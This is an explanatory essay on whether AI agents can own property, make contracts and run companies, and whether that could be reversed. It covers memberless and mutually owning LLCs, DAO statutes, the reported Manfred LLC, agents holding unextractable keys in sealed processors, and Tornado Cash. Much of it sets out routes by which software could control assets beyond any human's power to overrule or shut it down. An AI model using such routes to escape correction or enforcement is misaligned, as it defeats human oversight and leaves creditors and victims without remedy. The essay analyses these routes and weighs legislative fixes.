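# Letting AI agents hold property, make contracts and run companies, and whether that could be undone

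## What legal capacity is, and what AI agents can do under present law

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as making payments or signing documents, without a person approving each step. Businesses have begun to let such agents pay invoices, negotiate prices and order goods, but the agents own none of what they handle. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs, rather than as subjects with rights and duties.

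Lawmakers, lawyers and AI safety researchers now disagree about whether to keep it that way. Some proposals would let an AI system own assets, sign contracts and operate a company with no human in effective control. The effects of granting this capacity would depend largely on whether a government could take it back once other people had come to rely on it, and on where the income would go. Both depend on exactly what the government would be granting, which the usual term, "legal personhood", does little to clarify.

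### Legal personhood as a bundle

A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. Most lawyers have assumed that everything is either a person or a thing, which Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls the Orthodox View. On one common version of it, a single right or duty is enough to make something a person. Kurki prefers a Bundle Theory, on which personhood is a cluster of separate powers, protections and burdens, and a being can have some of them without the rest. For example, an infant can own a house, but someone else must manage it, and nobody holds the infant responsible for what it does.

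Companies have a different selection from the bundle. They can own property, make contracts and sue, but they cannot marry, as Bayern (2017) notes in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. They can also merge, which humans cannot do. Business organisations acquired their powers over time. A partnership at common law was only a relationship among people. It could not own property, so the partners held property for one another, and it could not sue, so they all went to court in their own names. Partnerships could not act in their own name until the 1900s, as Bayern recounts in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021). If lawmakers can add such powers one at a time, they can in principle remove them that way too.

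Each of these powers is a legal capacity. The ones that matter most for AI agents are the capacities to own property, to make contracts, and to sue or be sued. (The term has other uses. Kurki notes that civil lawyers mean by it the bare ability to hold rights, which an infant has, while disability lawyers often mean the power to decide one's own affairs, which an infant lacks.)

A legislature could impose duties on an AI without letting it own property, much as the slave states of the US South held slaves criminally responsible. But as Kurki points out in an earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), an AI can pay compensation or a fine only if it can own something to pay with. Anyone who won damages against an AI without property would collect nothing. Kurki suggests disabling the system as a sanction that doesn't require property. The threat could deter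 even an AI with no self-interest, because a capable system would take into account that it can't reach its goals once disabled.

### Who answers for an agent's acts today

The word "agent" has a different meaning in law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US common law on the subject. One person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent's acts then change the principal's legal position. Both must be persons. A comment in the Restatement, which Bayern quotes, excludes software from either role and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same legal consequences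 as the user of any other faulty instrument. Dalton Powell reads the Restatement the same way and expects truly autonomous systems to test that view.

The Restatement guides courts but is not legislation. Statutes reach the same result for contracts. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that drafts model statutes for the US states, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Under its section 14, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person's review) can form a contract even if no individual knew of the resulting terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* uses the same words. The drafters reasoned that the intention contract law normally requires comes from the people who program and use the machine. Section 9 of the uniform act attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters'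 comment counts the acts of the person's software as the person's own.

Federal law has a similar rule. The chapter of the U.S. Code on *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, which Congress enacted in 2000, protects contracts that electronic agents make, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The 1999 drafters anticipated something like present-day AI. They wrote in their comments that computers might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and so act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, they wrote, but they did not explain what that would change.

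### An agent that orders stock for a shop

Suppose Ines runs a kitchenware shop through a small company that she alone owns. She gives an AI agent access to the company's bank account and stock records and tells it to keep the shelves full. The agent finds that kettles are running low, negotiates with a wholesaler's sales software, and orders 100 kettles at $20 each. No human sees the order until the boxes arrive.

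There is still a contract. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gave almost the same example, in which a computer orders goods when it receives certain inventory information, and the order is attributable to the person whose computer placed it. So the shop's company owns the kettles and owes the wholesaler $2,000. If the company does not pay, the wholesaler can sue it. The agent owns and owes nothing, and nobody can sue it. Whatever the kettles earn goes to the company and through it to Ines.

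Suppose the agent orders 1,000 kettles by mistake. The uniform act gives a right to back out to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but not to the owner of an electronic agent that makes one. If the two sides had not agreed on a procedure for catching errors, Ines's company owes $20,000 unless the general law of mistake excuses it, which happens only in limited cases, such as when the wholesaler had reason to know that something had gone wrong.

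AI tools have already made errors when selling to customers. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose tools quoted the wrong prices and who honoured the quotes. Air Canada contested a comparable claim, telling a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument, according to a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. The commentary also describes a Californian statute of October 2025 that bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation, foreseeability and shares of fault. Under that statute, if Ines's agent injured somebody's business, both her company and the software's developer might have to defend themselves, and neither could plead that the agent had caused the harm autonomously.

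Commentators disagree about how well attribution will work as agents become more independent. A practitioner writing on Mondaq about agentic wallets (payment accounts that an AI operates) argues that the doctrine becomes harder to apply when a user sets only a broad objective, such as maximising yield, and the agent finds a strategy nobody had considered. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose white paper Jones Walker summarises, see much less of a problem. They argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds, so courts can assign responsibility for software's acts without making the software a person.

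Gervais and Nay seem to be right on the narrow point that there is somebody to sue as long as some person deployed the agent, even if the outcome is harsh on that person. The weakness is in the word "person", which the uniform act defines to include a limited liability company. If Ines were gone and the company remained, its order for kettles would still be attributable to a person in the statutory sense, although no human would be involved.

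### Three routes to wider capacity

A legislature can grant status directly, by passing a law that lets some kinds of AI system own property and make contracts. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki imagines an extreme case in which an AI owns property in its own name, trades shares, calculates that insider trading is worth the risk, gets caught, and pays the fines and compensation itself, while its designers owe nothing. Argentina's bill on non-human corporations and Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company, both from 2026, also depend on a legislature to create something new.

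If Bayern is right, the company route needs no new statute. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US company form, and depends on how its parts fit together.

Somebody forms an LLC by filing a short document with a US state. From then on the LLC is a legal person, separate from whoever formed it, and it can own property and make contracts. Its owners are its members. They may run it themselves, or they may leave that to managers, who need not be owners. The operating agreement, a private document, sets out who decides what, who receives money, and how the company ends. Members have the residual claim, meaning the right to whatever income or assets remain after the company has paid all its debts. They also have limited liability: they do not pay the company's debts from their own assets. If Ines's company is an LLC and cannot pay for the 1,000 kettles, the wholesaler can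 go after the stock and the bank balance but not her house. (Courts make exceptions, which lawyers call piercing the veil, mainly where owners have abused the form.)

The operating agreement can change most of this. Delaware's LLC statute sets a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". A traditional corporation has a board, and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation laws, requires board members to be natural persons, although shareholders can agree to do without a board. Bayern argues that an LLC's operating agreement alone can direct the company, and can require it to do whatever a given program outputs. The company would then own property and sign contracts as the program directed. He gives the example of a dog, which could control a company if the agreement named conditions the dog could trigger.

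Bayern bases this argument on the wording of statutes, not on a court decision about such a company. If he is right, the arrangement can formally exist without meaningful human control, meaning an identifiable person who can understand, overrule and stop what the system does, and who is accountable for it. The company may still have a member, but one who is passive and powerless. The memberless LLC goes further, because it has no remaining owner at all.

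Software can control assets in practice without legal recognition. Any program that has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, because the network does not check whether the spender is a person. Bayern wrote in 2014 that Bitcoin lets software control significant wealth "in a functionally meaningful sense, in its own right". This control is not a legal capacity. If a thief copied the key and emptied the wallet, the software could not sue to recover the money. A creditor of the software would also have nobody to sue.

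### What "hard to reverse" can mean

A legal capacity can be taken back in two ways. A court or regulator can dissolve one AI-run entity (individual dissolution), or a change in the law can remove the capacity from all AI-run entities (general withdrawal).

Company law has long provided ways to dissolve a single company without affecting others. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model for state LLC statutes, a court can dissolve an LLC, and so can a state official, for instance over unpaid fees. The company then winds up by selling its assets, paying its creditors and giving what remains to its members.

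General withdrawal has had far less attention. The most useful starting point is Alexander and colleagues' distinction between persons that the law constitutes and persons that it only recognises. Companies, unlike rivers, exist only because a legal body created them, and that body can also end their existence. Human beings have rights because of facts about what they are, and repealing a law doesn't change those facts. An AI whose status rests on company law is therefore revocable in principle. If a legislature instead recognised an AI as it recognises a human, the AI's rights would include due process and a right to life under most countries' laws, and repeal would look more like harming the AI than amending a law.

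Revocable in principle can still be hard in practice, for three unrelated reasons.

A constitution may prevent a legislature from withdrawing legal capacity that an earlier statute gave. Kurki notes that US corporations already have some constitutional rights. A state also cannot repeal another state's statute, and US courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it. Bayern concludes that one permissive state would be enough for autonomous businesses to exist.

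Or the legislature has the power to repeal, but using it would impose too great a loss on those who relied on the grant. If there were 50,000 companies like the kettle shop, each run by an agent without anyone like Ines, they would have leases, unpaid suppliers, lenders, and customers with warranties on the day of repeal. Unless somebody took over those contracts and that property, the losses would fall on people who had simply trusted the law as it stood. These losses grow with time and the number of companies, so a capacity that could be withdrawn with small losses in its second year may be ruinous to withdraw in its twentieth. The losses might also come to depend on human economic relevance, which is how much the economy still needs people as workers, owners or customers, and so responds to them.

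Finally, officials may no longer be able to enforce a valid repeal or court order. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how the law makes companies "addressable" through registration, designated agents and headquarters. An order to dissolve a company works because it reaches somebody who can carry it out. Software that holds its own keys and runs on rented servers in several countries may have no such address. A court could still order the hosting firms and currency exchanges that deal with the software to cut it off, so the difficulty of enforcement depends a good deal on how many of those firms are within the court's reach. Changing the law would do little here, because the software never needed legal capacity to spend the money.

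## The memberless company: giving software an LLC with no owner

Software that holds its own cryptocurrency keys can spend money, but it cannot own a warehouse or sue a supplier. Shawn Bayern, who teaches law at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US company law already offers a way around this. The software would control an LLC whose last member has left, and the LLC, as a legal person, could do these things. Bayern has since developed the idea in several articles and answered critics who think courts would never allow it.

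### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets the technique out in four steps. Ines, the owner of the kitchenware shop, could follow them like this:

1. She forms an LLC by filing the usual document with a state, and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever her AI agent decides, within any limits she cares to write in.
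3. She transfers to the LLC the computers that the agent runs on and any intellectual property in the software.
4. She withdraws as a member (the statutes call this "dissociating"), and nobody takes her place.

The company can now own kettles, sign a lease and sue the wholesaler, and nobody inside it has the power to overrule the agent.

The second step relies on what *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparative study by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. A contract can make people's rights depend on any fact a court can verify, including a program's output. Some firms already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz has suggested that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much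 vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary.

The program can be simple. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud computing and an escrow agent, both feasible with 2019 technology. The company does need some way to respond to lawsuits, because a defendant who fails to answer can lose by default. The founder could arrange this in advance by retaining a lawyer with authority only to defend the company.

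Ines would not escape all responsibility by leaving, because limited liability does not protect members from liability for their own wrongs. Bayern thinks that if she had released a dangerous system, its victims could probably sue her for negligence, with or without the LLC.

### The 90-day rule

The fourth step is the most likely to fail. More than twenty states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, according to Bayern's post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Under that act, an LLC dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Ines's company would therefore have to start winding up 90 days after she left, unless her operating agreement can change this rule.

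Company statutes contain mandatory rules, which bind every company, and default rules, which apply only where the owners have not agreed otherwise. Section 110(c) of the uniform act's 2006 text lists the mandatory rules. As Bayern reads it, the list includes a court's power to dissolve an LLC when a member complains of fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. An operating agreement could therefore lengthen the 90 days or abolish the limit.

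In 2014 he allowed that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he had better evidence. The drafters of a 2013 revision had commented that everything in the dissolution section is a default rule except the paragraphs on dissolution by a court or a state official. The comment makes an oversight unlikely, but it is not part of any statute, and each state chooses its own wording.

New York's wording is more explicit. An LLC there may go without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", though a sceptical judge might question whether an unlimited time counts as a "period". Virginia allows an LLC to come into existence with no members, and its statute sets no default deadline for finding one after the last member leaves.

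Even if the override failed, the company would still exist on the ninety-first day. Dissolution only begins the winding-up, during which an LLC can still sue and defend itself. Bayern points out that this phase can last for years and that nonmembers can manage it, so software might stay in charge for a while. But a company that is winding up would be a poor vehicle for a business meant to last.

### Two LLCs that own each other

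Bayern has another version in case a court insists that an LLC have a member. Ines forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that leaves all decisions to the agent. She has A admit B as a member and B admit A, then withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, so the 90-day period never starts, even though neither has a human member.

Traditional corporate law partly guards against such circular ownership. In Delaware, shares in a corporation carry no vote if the corporation holds them itself or through another corporation that it controls, because directors could otherwise use them to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually have no such rule. Adding one wouldn't help much, because the arrangement works even if neither company ever votes. Delaware's draft law on AI companies would go further by barring one such company from owning another.

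Bayern also describes companies that keep human members but leave them powerless. A founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven absentees would block a proposal. To be safe, the founder could pay twenty members to promise to always vote no. Four friends could get the same result more cheaply by requiring unanimity and signing contracts not to interfere with the algorithm.

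All of these differ from the simplest arrangement, in which Ines stays on as sole member and leaves the agent alone. She could then rewrite the operating agreement whenever she liked and take the profits, so the agent would run the shop only as long as she allowed it.

### Where the money goes

Once the last member leaves, nobody is entitled to what remains after the company pays its debts. The shop's earnings on its kettles stay in the company, and the agent can reinvest them, cut prices, or pay them to anyone the operating agreement names. Bayern compares such a business to a nonprofit that needs very little supervision, and suggests that a network of vending machines with no owner might undercut its competitors because it doesn't need to make a profit.

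People can still benefit from a memberless company. Bayern's 2019 article gives the example of a company whose software awards grants to people who produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He also mentions beneficiaries who receive money from a company but have no vote in it, which fits a distinction in North Carolina's statute between a member and an "economic interest owner". But whether people benefit in these ways depends on what the founder wrote before leaving. If she named no beneficiaries, the income need never reach a human except as wages, rent or payment for supplies. In the circular version, A and B own each other's profits.

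The technique has limited appeal because Ines would give up her income along with her control, which few shopkeepers would want to do. Bayern expects that some founders will do it for the technical challenge or because they want a service that runs at cost, and that future customers might contribute the starting capital. A founder who cared about money could lend to the company before leaving and collect interest, though she would then have a creditor's claim that a court could trace.

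### Scherer's objections

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) argues that an LLC cannot outlive its last member. He had made the case earlier in blog posts, and in Bayern's account the legal argument rests largely on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Under the uniform act, every LLC is either member-managed or manager-managed, which seems to imply that it has members or managers. Scherer also argues that an operating agreement cannot determine when an LLC must dissolve, because the act does not expressly authorise it to.

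Bayern answers each of these objections. The New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute allows an LLC to spend 180 days or longer without members. If the definition were strict, the company would cease to exist on the first day. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so the two labels cover every possible LLC, including one without members. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the act, has told its drafters since 1953: "Do not include substantive provisions in a definition." The act also lists what an agreement may not change, and the 90-day dissolution rule isn't on the list.

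Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his examples of lawful memberless companies prove less than he needs. Some are provisions that cover a gap in ownership, such as the weeks in which heirs decide whether to join a family company. Others allow "shelf" LLCs, which a lawyer forms in advance and keeps until a client wants one. Bayern concedes that these uses are more limited than his own. A judge could accept all of them and still refuse to let a company remain memberless permanently.

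German lawyers have argued about this since 1915, when Max Hachenburg claimed that a limited company could survive indefinitely without members. According to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing opinion in Germany is that a memberless company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One reason is that the company has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this reason is much weaker once an autonomous system can make them.

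Scherer's broader objection is that courts would regard a company without people as absurd. Bayern responds by asking how such a case would reach a court. Suppose a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. It is also unclear what the court should order, since it would be unfair to return the house to the seller and let the seller keep the price. An online service run this way might have completed millions of transactions before anyone challenged it.

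This is a good argument against reversing past sales but a weak one against closing the company, because winding up the LLC would leave the past sale of the house valid and stop the LLC from buying another house.

Scherer objects only to the company with no members. He accepts that the circular version could give software effective control, and Bayern quotes him as seeing no provisions "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". So if Scherer is right, Ines needs two companies instead of one. Bayern cites no case in which a court has considered either arrangement, so for now both men are predicting what judges would do.

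### Why one permissive state may be enough

A ruling against memberless companies in one state's courts would not settle the question for other states. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs the relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever it does business. The US Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE* in 1982, and Delaware's highest court described it as well established in 2005.

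If Ines forms her LLC in Virginia and sells kettles in Ohio, an Ohio court would therefore look to Virginia law to decide who may act for the company and whether it needs a member. Ohio could still regulate the company's dealings with outsiders, and its rules on sales tax, unsafe goods and misleading advertisements would apply as they do to any other shop.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that company law affects strangers too, because it determines who can "inhabit" a company and what the public can find out about it. The doctrine's defenders assume that a company's internal rules affect only people who chose to join, so there is little harm in letting those people choose a state as well. LoPucki's objection is especially strong for a memberless LLC, because nobody chose to join it and its rules can affect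 only outsiders.

### Crime, and competition for incorporations

LoPucki accepts that Bayern's technique works but thinks it is dangerous. He argues that algorithms can already take exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. He expects these "algorithmic entities" to prosper first in crime, because their advantage over human-run companies is greatest there. Software can't be arrested or deterred by the threat of prison, and it can copy itself and sacrifice the copies. The company would give it a respectable identity to trade under. One of his examples is a program that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

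The argument depends heavily on concealment. Once investigators know which company they are looking for, they can freeze its bank account and ask a court to dissolve it. LoPucki answers that they often won't know, because most US states sell anonymous companies and do not themselves know who controls them. Human criminals already exploit this. His claims about criminal software were a forecast in 2018, based on expert surveys and thought experiments, and he had no actual cases to report.

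LoPucki's argument about competition between states does not depend on how criminal the software would be. States earn revenue from incorporations, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. He concludes that such a system tends towards "no meaningful regulation at all". A state that banned algorithmic control would mostly lose the business to other states. Congress could end the competition by imposing a national rule, but he notes that it left the system alone even after a financial crisis that many people blamed on failures of corporate law.

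Daniel Gervais and John Nay (2023) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same legal possibility. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an article in *Science*, they write that entities "not directed by humans" may for the first time enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. ("Interspecific" means between species.) They would rather put AI inside a legal form than try to ban powerful systems, since a company gives courts and regulators a definite target. A Technical.ly article on the subject describes how an AI might run an LLC and trade in digital currencies in a state that doesn't require LLCs to have human members.

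Bayern sketched terms for such a bargain in 2014. The state would permit memberless LLCs, and in return each would pay an annual fee, maintain a digital address for receiving court papers, and pay any judgment against it or stop operating. This would make software that has a company easier to sue than software that has none. But suing the company achieves little if it has no money. Piercing the veil to reach the owners' assets would gain a creditor nothing, because a memberless LLC has no owners, and in the circular version the only owner is another shell. Gervais and Nay's proposal would therefore need something like compulsory insurance or minimum capital to protect anyone.

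### State laws on software-managed organisations

While the professors argued over general LLC law, several states passed laws for businesses that run on computer code (Reyes, 2021, *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*). The laws mostly concern decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO makes its decisions through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain, and its participants often vote with digital tokens. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the laws in force by June 2025. Wyoming lets a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. Tennessee lets an LLC form as a decentralised organisation, or convert into one, and use smart contracts to manage itself. Utah has created a separate type of entity with limited liability, so a DAO there doesn't need to form an LLC. The list also includes Vermont and New Hampshire.

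These laws strengthen the second of Bayern's four steps, because a court can hardly call it absurd for software to govern a company once a legislature has expressly allowed it. The Vermont statute that Bayern quotes, for example, permits governance by blockchain "in whole or in part". The laws give much less support to the step in which the last member leaves. Tennessee requires at least one member to sign the founding document, and an organisation whose token holders vote on its affairs is not memberless in Bayern's sense.

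The LessWrong post describes another route. Some AI systems can already hold tokens and operate smart contracts, so they could vote. A human would help form a Tennessee organisation in which AIs held most of the membership interests. The AIs would then vote for it to create a second organisation and hire a lawyer to file the papers. Another part of Tennessee law defines "person" to include companies, so the first organisation should qualify as a founder of the second.

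That last inference looks sound, because companies form other companies all the time. The weak point is the earlier step, in which the AIs hold the membership interests. A blockchain will count a vote from any wallet, but a court deciding who the members are would probably look for the people or companies behind the wallets, since software is not yet a legal person that can own anything.

### Manfred

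In May 2026 a firm announced what sounded like a working example. Claw Times (2026), a website that covers AI agents, reported that an agent called Manfred had formed its own LLC on May 1. Manfred runs on ClawBank, a financial platform for AI agents. Its developer, Justice Conder, told the cryptocurrency news outlet CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before. Manfred reportedly applied for a federal tax number, opened an insured bank account, and created a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies, without a human directing any step.

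A state creates an LLC when it accepts a founding document, and none of those acts creates one. A tax number does not show who owns a company. Claw Times does not name the state where Manfred's company was formed, the person who signed for it, or its member of record. Those facts would show whether anything new has happened, and ClawBank's announcement does not confirm them.

According to Claw Times, no US statute expressly prohibits an AI from incorporating a company, provided that a human co-signs at the filing stage. So a human presumably did sign, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent completed the process alone. Several states have meanwhile banned legal personhood for AI.

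Under present law an agent can't own property, including a share of a company, so Claw Times is wrong that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself". The LLC's member may be a person or another company, in which case Manfred works for that owner, much as Ines's agent worked for her, and the owner gets the profits. If the LLC has no member, its survival depends on its operating agreement. For example, if the last human had withdrawn on May 1 and the agreement had left the uniform act's 90-day rule in place, the company would have begun to dissolve at the end of July.

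The company's member, if it has one, could presumably close it. Otherwise a court or an official in the unnamed state would have to do so. The bank could make trading difficult by closing the account. It should also have a record of somebody behind Manfred, because US banks have to verify their customers.

ClawBank describes its long-term model as a "zero-human company", meaning one that needs no person in its day-to-day operations. That is more modest than the headline, since an ordinary LLC with a passive owner already fits the description. Manfred is better evidence that an agent can fill in forms and open accounts than that anyone has carried out Bayern's fourth step.

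### What a legislature would have to amend

Bayern ends his blog post by claiming that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" could now prevent autonomous entities. He was more cautious in the 2019 article, where he wrote that legislatures could repeal the relevant statutes "in due course". How large a change they would need depends on which arrangement they want to stop.

Ending the memberless LLC would take about one sentence of legislation. States that follow the uniform act would add the 90-day rule, section 701(a)(3), to the list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change (section 110(c) of the 2006 text and section 105(c) of the later version). New York would delete the words that let an agreement choose another period. Virginia would have to write a deadline, because it has none.

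To stop two LLCs from owning each other, a legislature would need a new rule requiring every LLC to have a human member or a chain of owners that ends in a human. The rule would have to apply throughout the company's life, because a check only at filing, when Ines is still a member, would miss the scheme. The rule would also need an exception for LLCs that belong to charities, which have human directors but no owners.

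Bayern's claim is most convincing for companies with powerless members. Under sections 110(a)(4) and 112(a) of the uniform act, the operating agreement can set how hard it is to amend. To prevent this, a legislature would have to limit that difficulty and give some identifiable person a right, which no contract could waive, to overrule the software. These changes would affect ordinary businesses, many of which require large majorities for important decisions and let software handle orders and pay. Bayern may be right that there is no clear line between an autonomous company and a nearly autonomous one, but company law often uses arbitrary lines, such as the 90 days a company may go without members.

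Enforcement would also require disclosure, because operating agreements are private and, as Bayern observes, a founder could register a false member. The public filing would have to name the human who can overrule the software, with a penalty for lying. If LoPucki is right that algorithms can also control corporations and partnerships, the laws governing those would need similar amendments. Either Congress or every state would have to act, or the objecting states would have to stop deferring to the state of formation on this one question. It is unsettled how far the Constitution would let them do that.

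So Bayern overstates how hard it would be to legislate against his original technique, but he is closer to right about the whole family of substitutes. For a legislature that is content to require a reachable human in every company, the number of legislatures that would have to change their law is a bigger obstacle than the amount of law to rewrite.

If a legislature stopped allowing memberless LLCs, it could give each existing one a year to find a human member and order it to wind up if it found none. Landlords, lenders and suppliers would keep their claims in either case, so the change would do them little harm while such companies are few and solvent. Deciding who gets the surplus would be harder. Anyone who joined Ines's old company as its only member would acquire the entire residual claim, perhaps for nothing. If nobody joined, the company would sell its stock, pay its debts, and have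 no one to give the rest to. The statute would have to name a recipient, and more people would compete for the surplus the longer the software had been trading at a profit.

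## Software that holds assets with no owner, and proposals for a limited legal status

Software needs a memberless LLC only for things that the law reserves for legal persons, such as a lease or the right to sue. An agent that trades only digital goods can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead. No state has a record of such an agent, which makes it harder to deal with than a memberless company. Some scholars have therefore proposed giving it a limited legal status so that courts have something to act on.

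### Spending without owning

An agent that has a wallet's private key can spend what is in the wallet without having legal capacity. The wallet has a public address, which works like an account number. Circuit Judge Don Willett explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that the key holder makes a payment by sending the network a request with a small fee. Another participant, called a validator, verifies the request and updates the blockchain, the ledger that all the network's computers share.

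Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that opening a bank account takes a passport or social security number, which no agent can have. An agent can instead generate its own pair of cryptographic keys when it starts up and begin trading at once. To receive money, it only has to give out its address.

Agents can also make deals with each other that neither could enforce in court. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to do a computation and puts the payment into a smart contract, which releases the money when the second agent submits proof that it has finished. This works for terms a program can check, but it wouldn't help in a dispute about whether a shipment of kettles was defective.

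Whoever sets up an agent can usually keep a copy of its key and take back control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a way to prevent that. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that outsiders cannot inspect, and generates its keys there. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the keys or sign in its place. The agents on Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024, run on this kind of infrastructure. They have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. An agent that runs out of money stops, but anyone can revive it, even decades later, by topping up its wallet.

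An agent's owner can collect what the agent earns beyond its running costs. Once the agent has no owner, the surplus stays in its wallet, and it can spend the money on more computing power or on copies of itself.

### What a court can reach

Suppose Ines gives an agent its own wallet and lets it sell price forecasts to other shops and pay for its servers out of its earnings. Then she dies, and nobody else has the key. The money still legally has an owner, because it passes to her heirs, or to the state if she has none. But the heirs can't spend it, and the agent goes on selling forecasts.

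A customer then wins a $60,000 judgment against her estate over forecasts that the agent made up. The agent controls $90,000, in three equal parts:

- $30,000 is in an account that Ines opened at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange holds the keys, so a court can order it to pay the customer.
- $30,000 is in stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a dollar each. An issuer that can freeze tokens could stop the agent from spending them. The customer gets paid only if the issuer will also redeem them in the customer's favour.
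- $30,000 is in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which has no issuer to freeze it. If Ines left a copy of the key in a drawer, the court can order her executor to use it. If the key exists only inside a sealed processor, nobody can carry out the order.

The court could also order the hosting company to switch off the agent's servers. That might not stop the forecasts, because the agent could have copies on other machines. If it did stop them, the ether would stay in the wallet, where neither the agent nor the customer could reach it.

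Hu and Fangting expect enforcement to move to the edges of the network, where stablecoin issuers freeze funds, websites delist the agent and data services refuse to serve it. They call this "quarantine rather than culling". How well it works depends on what the software needs from outside. An AI agent needs processors and a model to run on, but a simple smart contract needs only the blockchain. That makes the contract harder to quarantine, as the US government found with Tornado Cash.

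### Tornado Cash

In 2019 a group of developers uploaded a set of smart contracts called Tornado Cash to Ethereum. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool, receives a secret password, and later withdraws 100 ether to a different address. When many people do this, observers can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. One user wanted to donate to the Ukrainian war effort without Russian hackers finding out, while others were laundering stolen money.

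The developers could at first change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made it permanently impossible for anyone, including the developers, to alter or remove at least twenty contracts.

On August 8, 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US Treasury sanctions, blacklisted the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its contracts. According to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through them, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the pools, and six users sued.

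The main sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. On November 26, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. It also ruled that they were not "contracts" in the ordinary sense, which need two parties, or "services", which need human effort. The trial court had compared them to a vending machine, but the appeals court distinguished them because a vending machine has an owner, according to the law firm Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

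The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It also argued in a filing that the lawsuit was now moot, and the plaintiffs objected, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In that filing, the Treasury stressed that the ruling did not cover contracts that somebody can still change, and that the court had not decided whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that could be sanctioned.

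The authorities had more success pursuing Tornado Cash's developers than its code. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, and US prosecutors indicted Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Semenov stayed on the sanctions list after the Treasury delisted Tornado Cash, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

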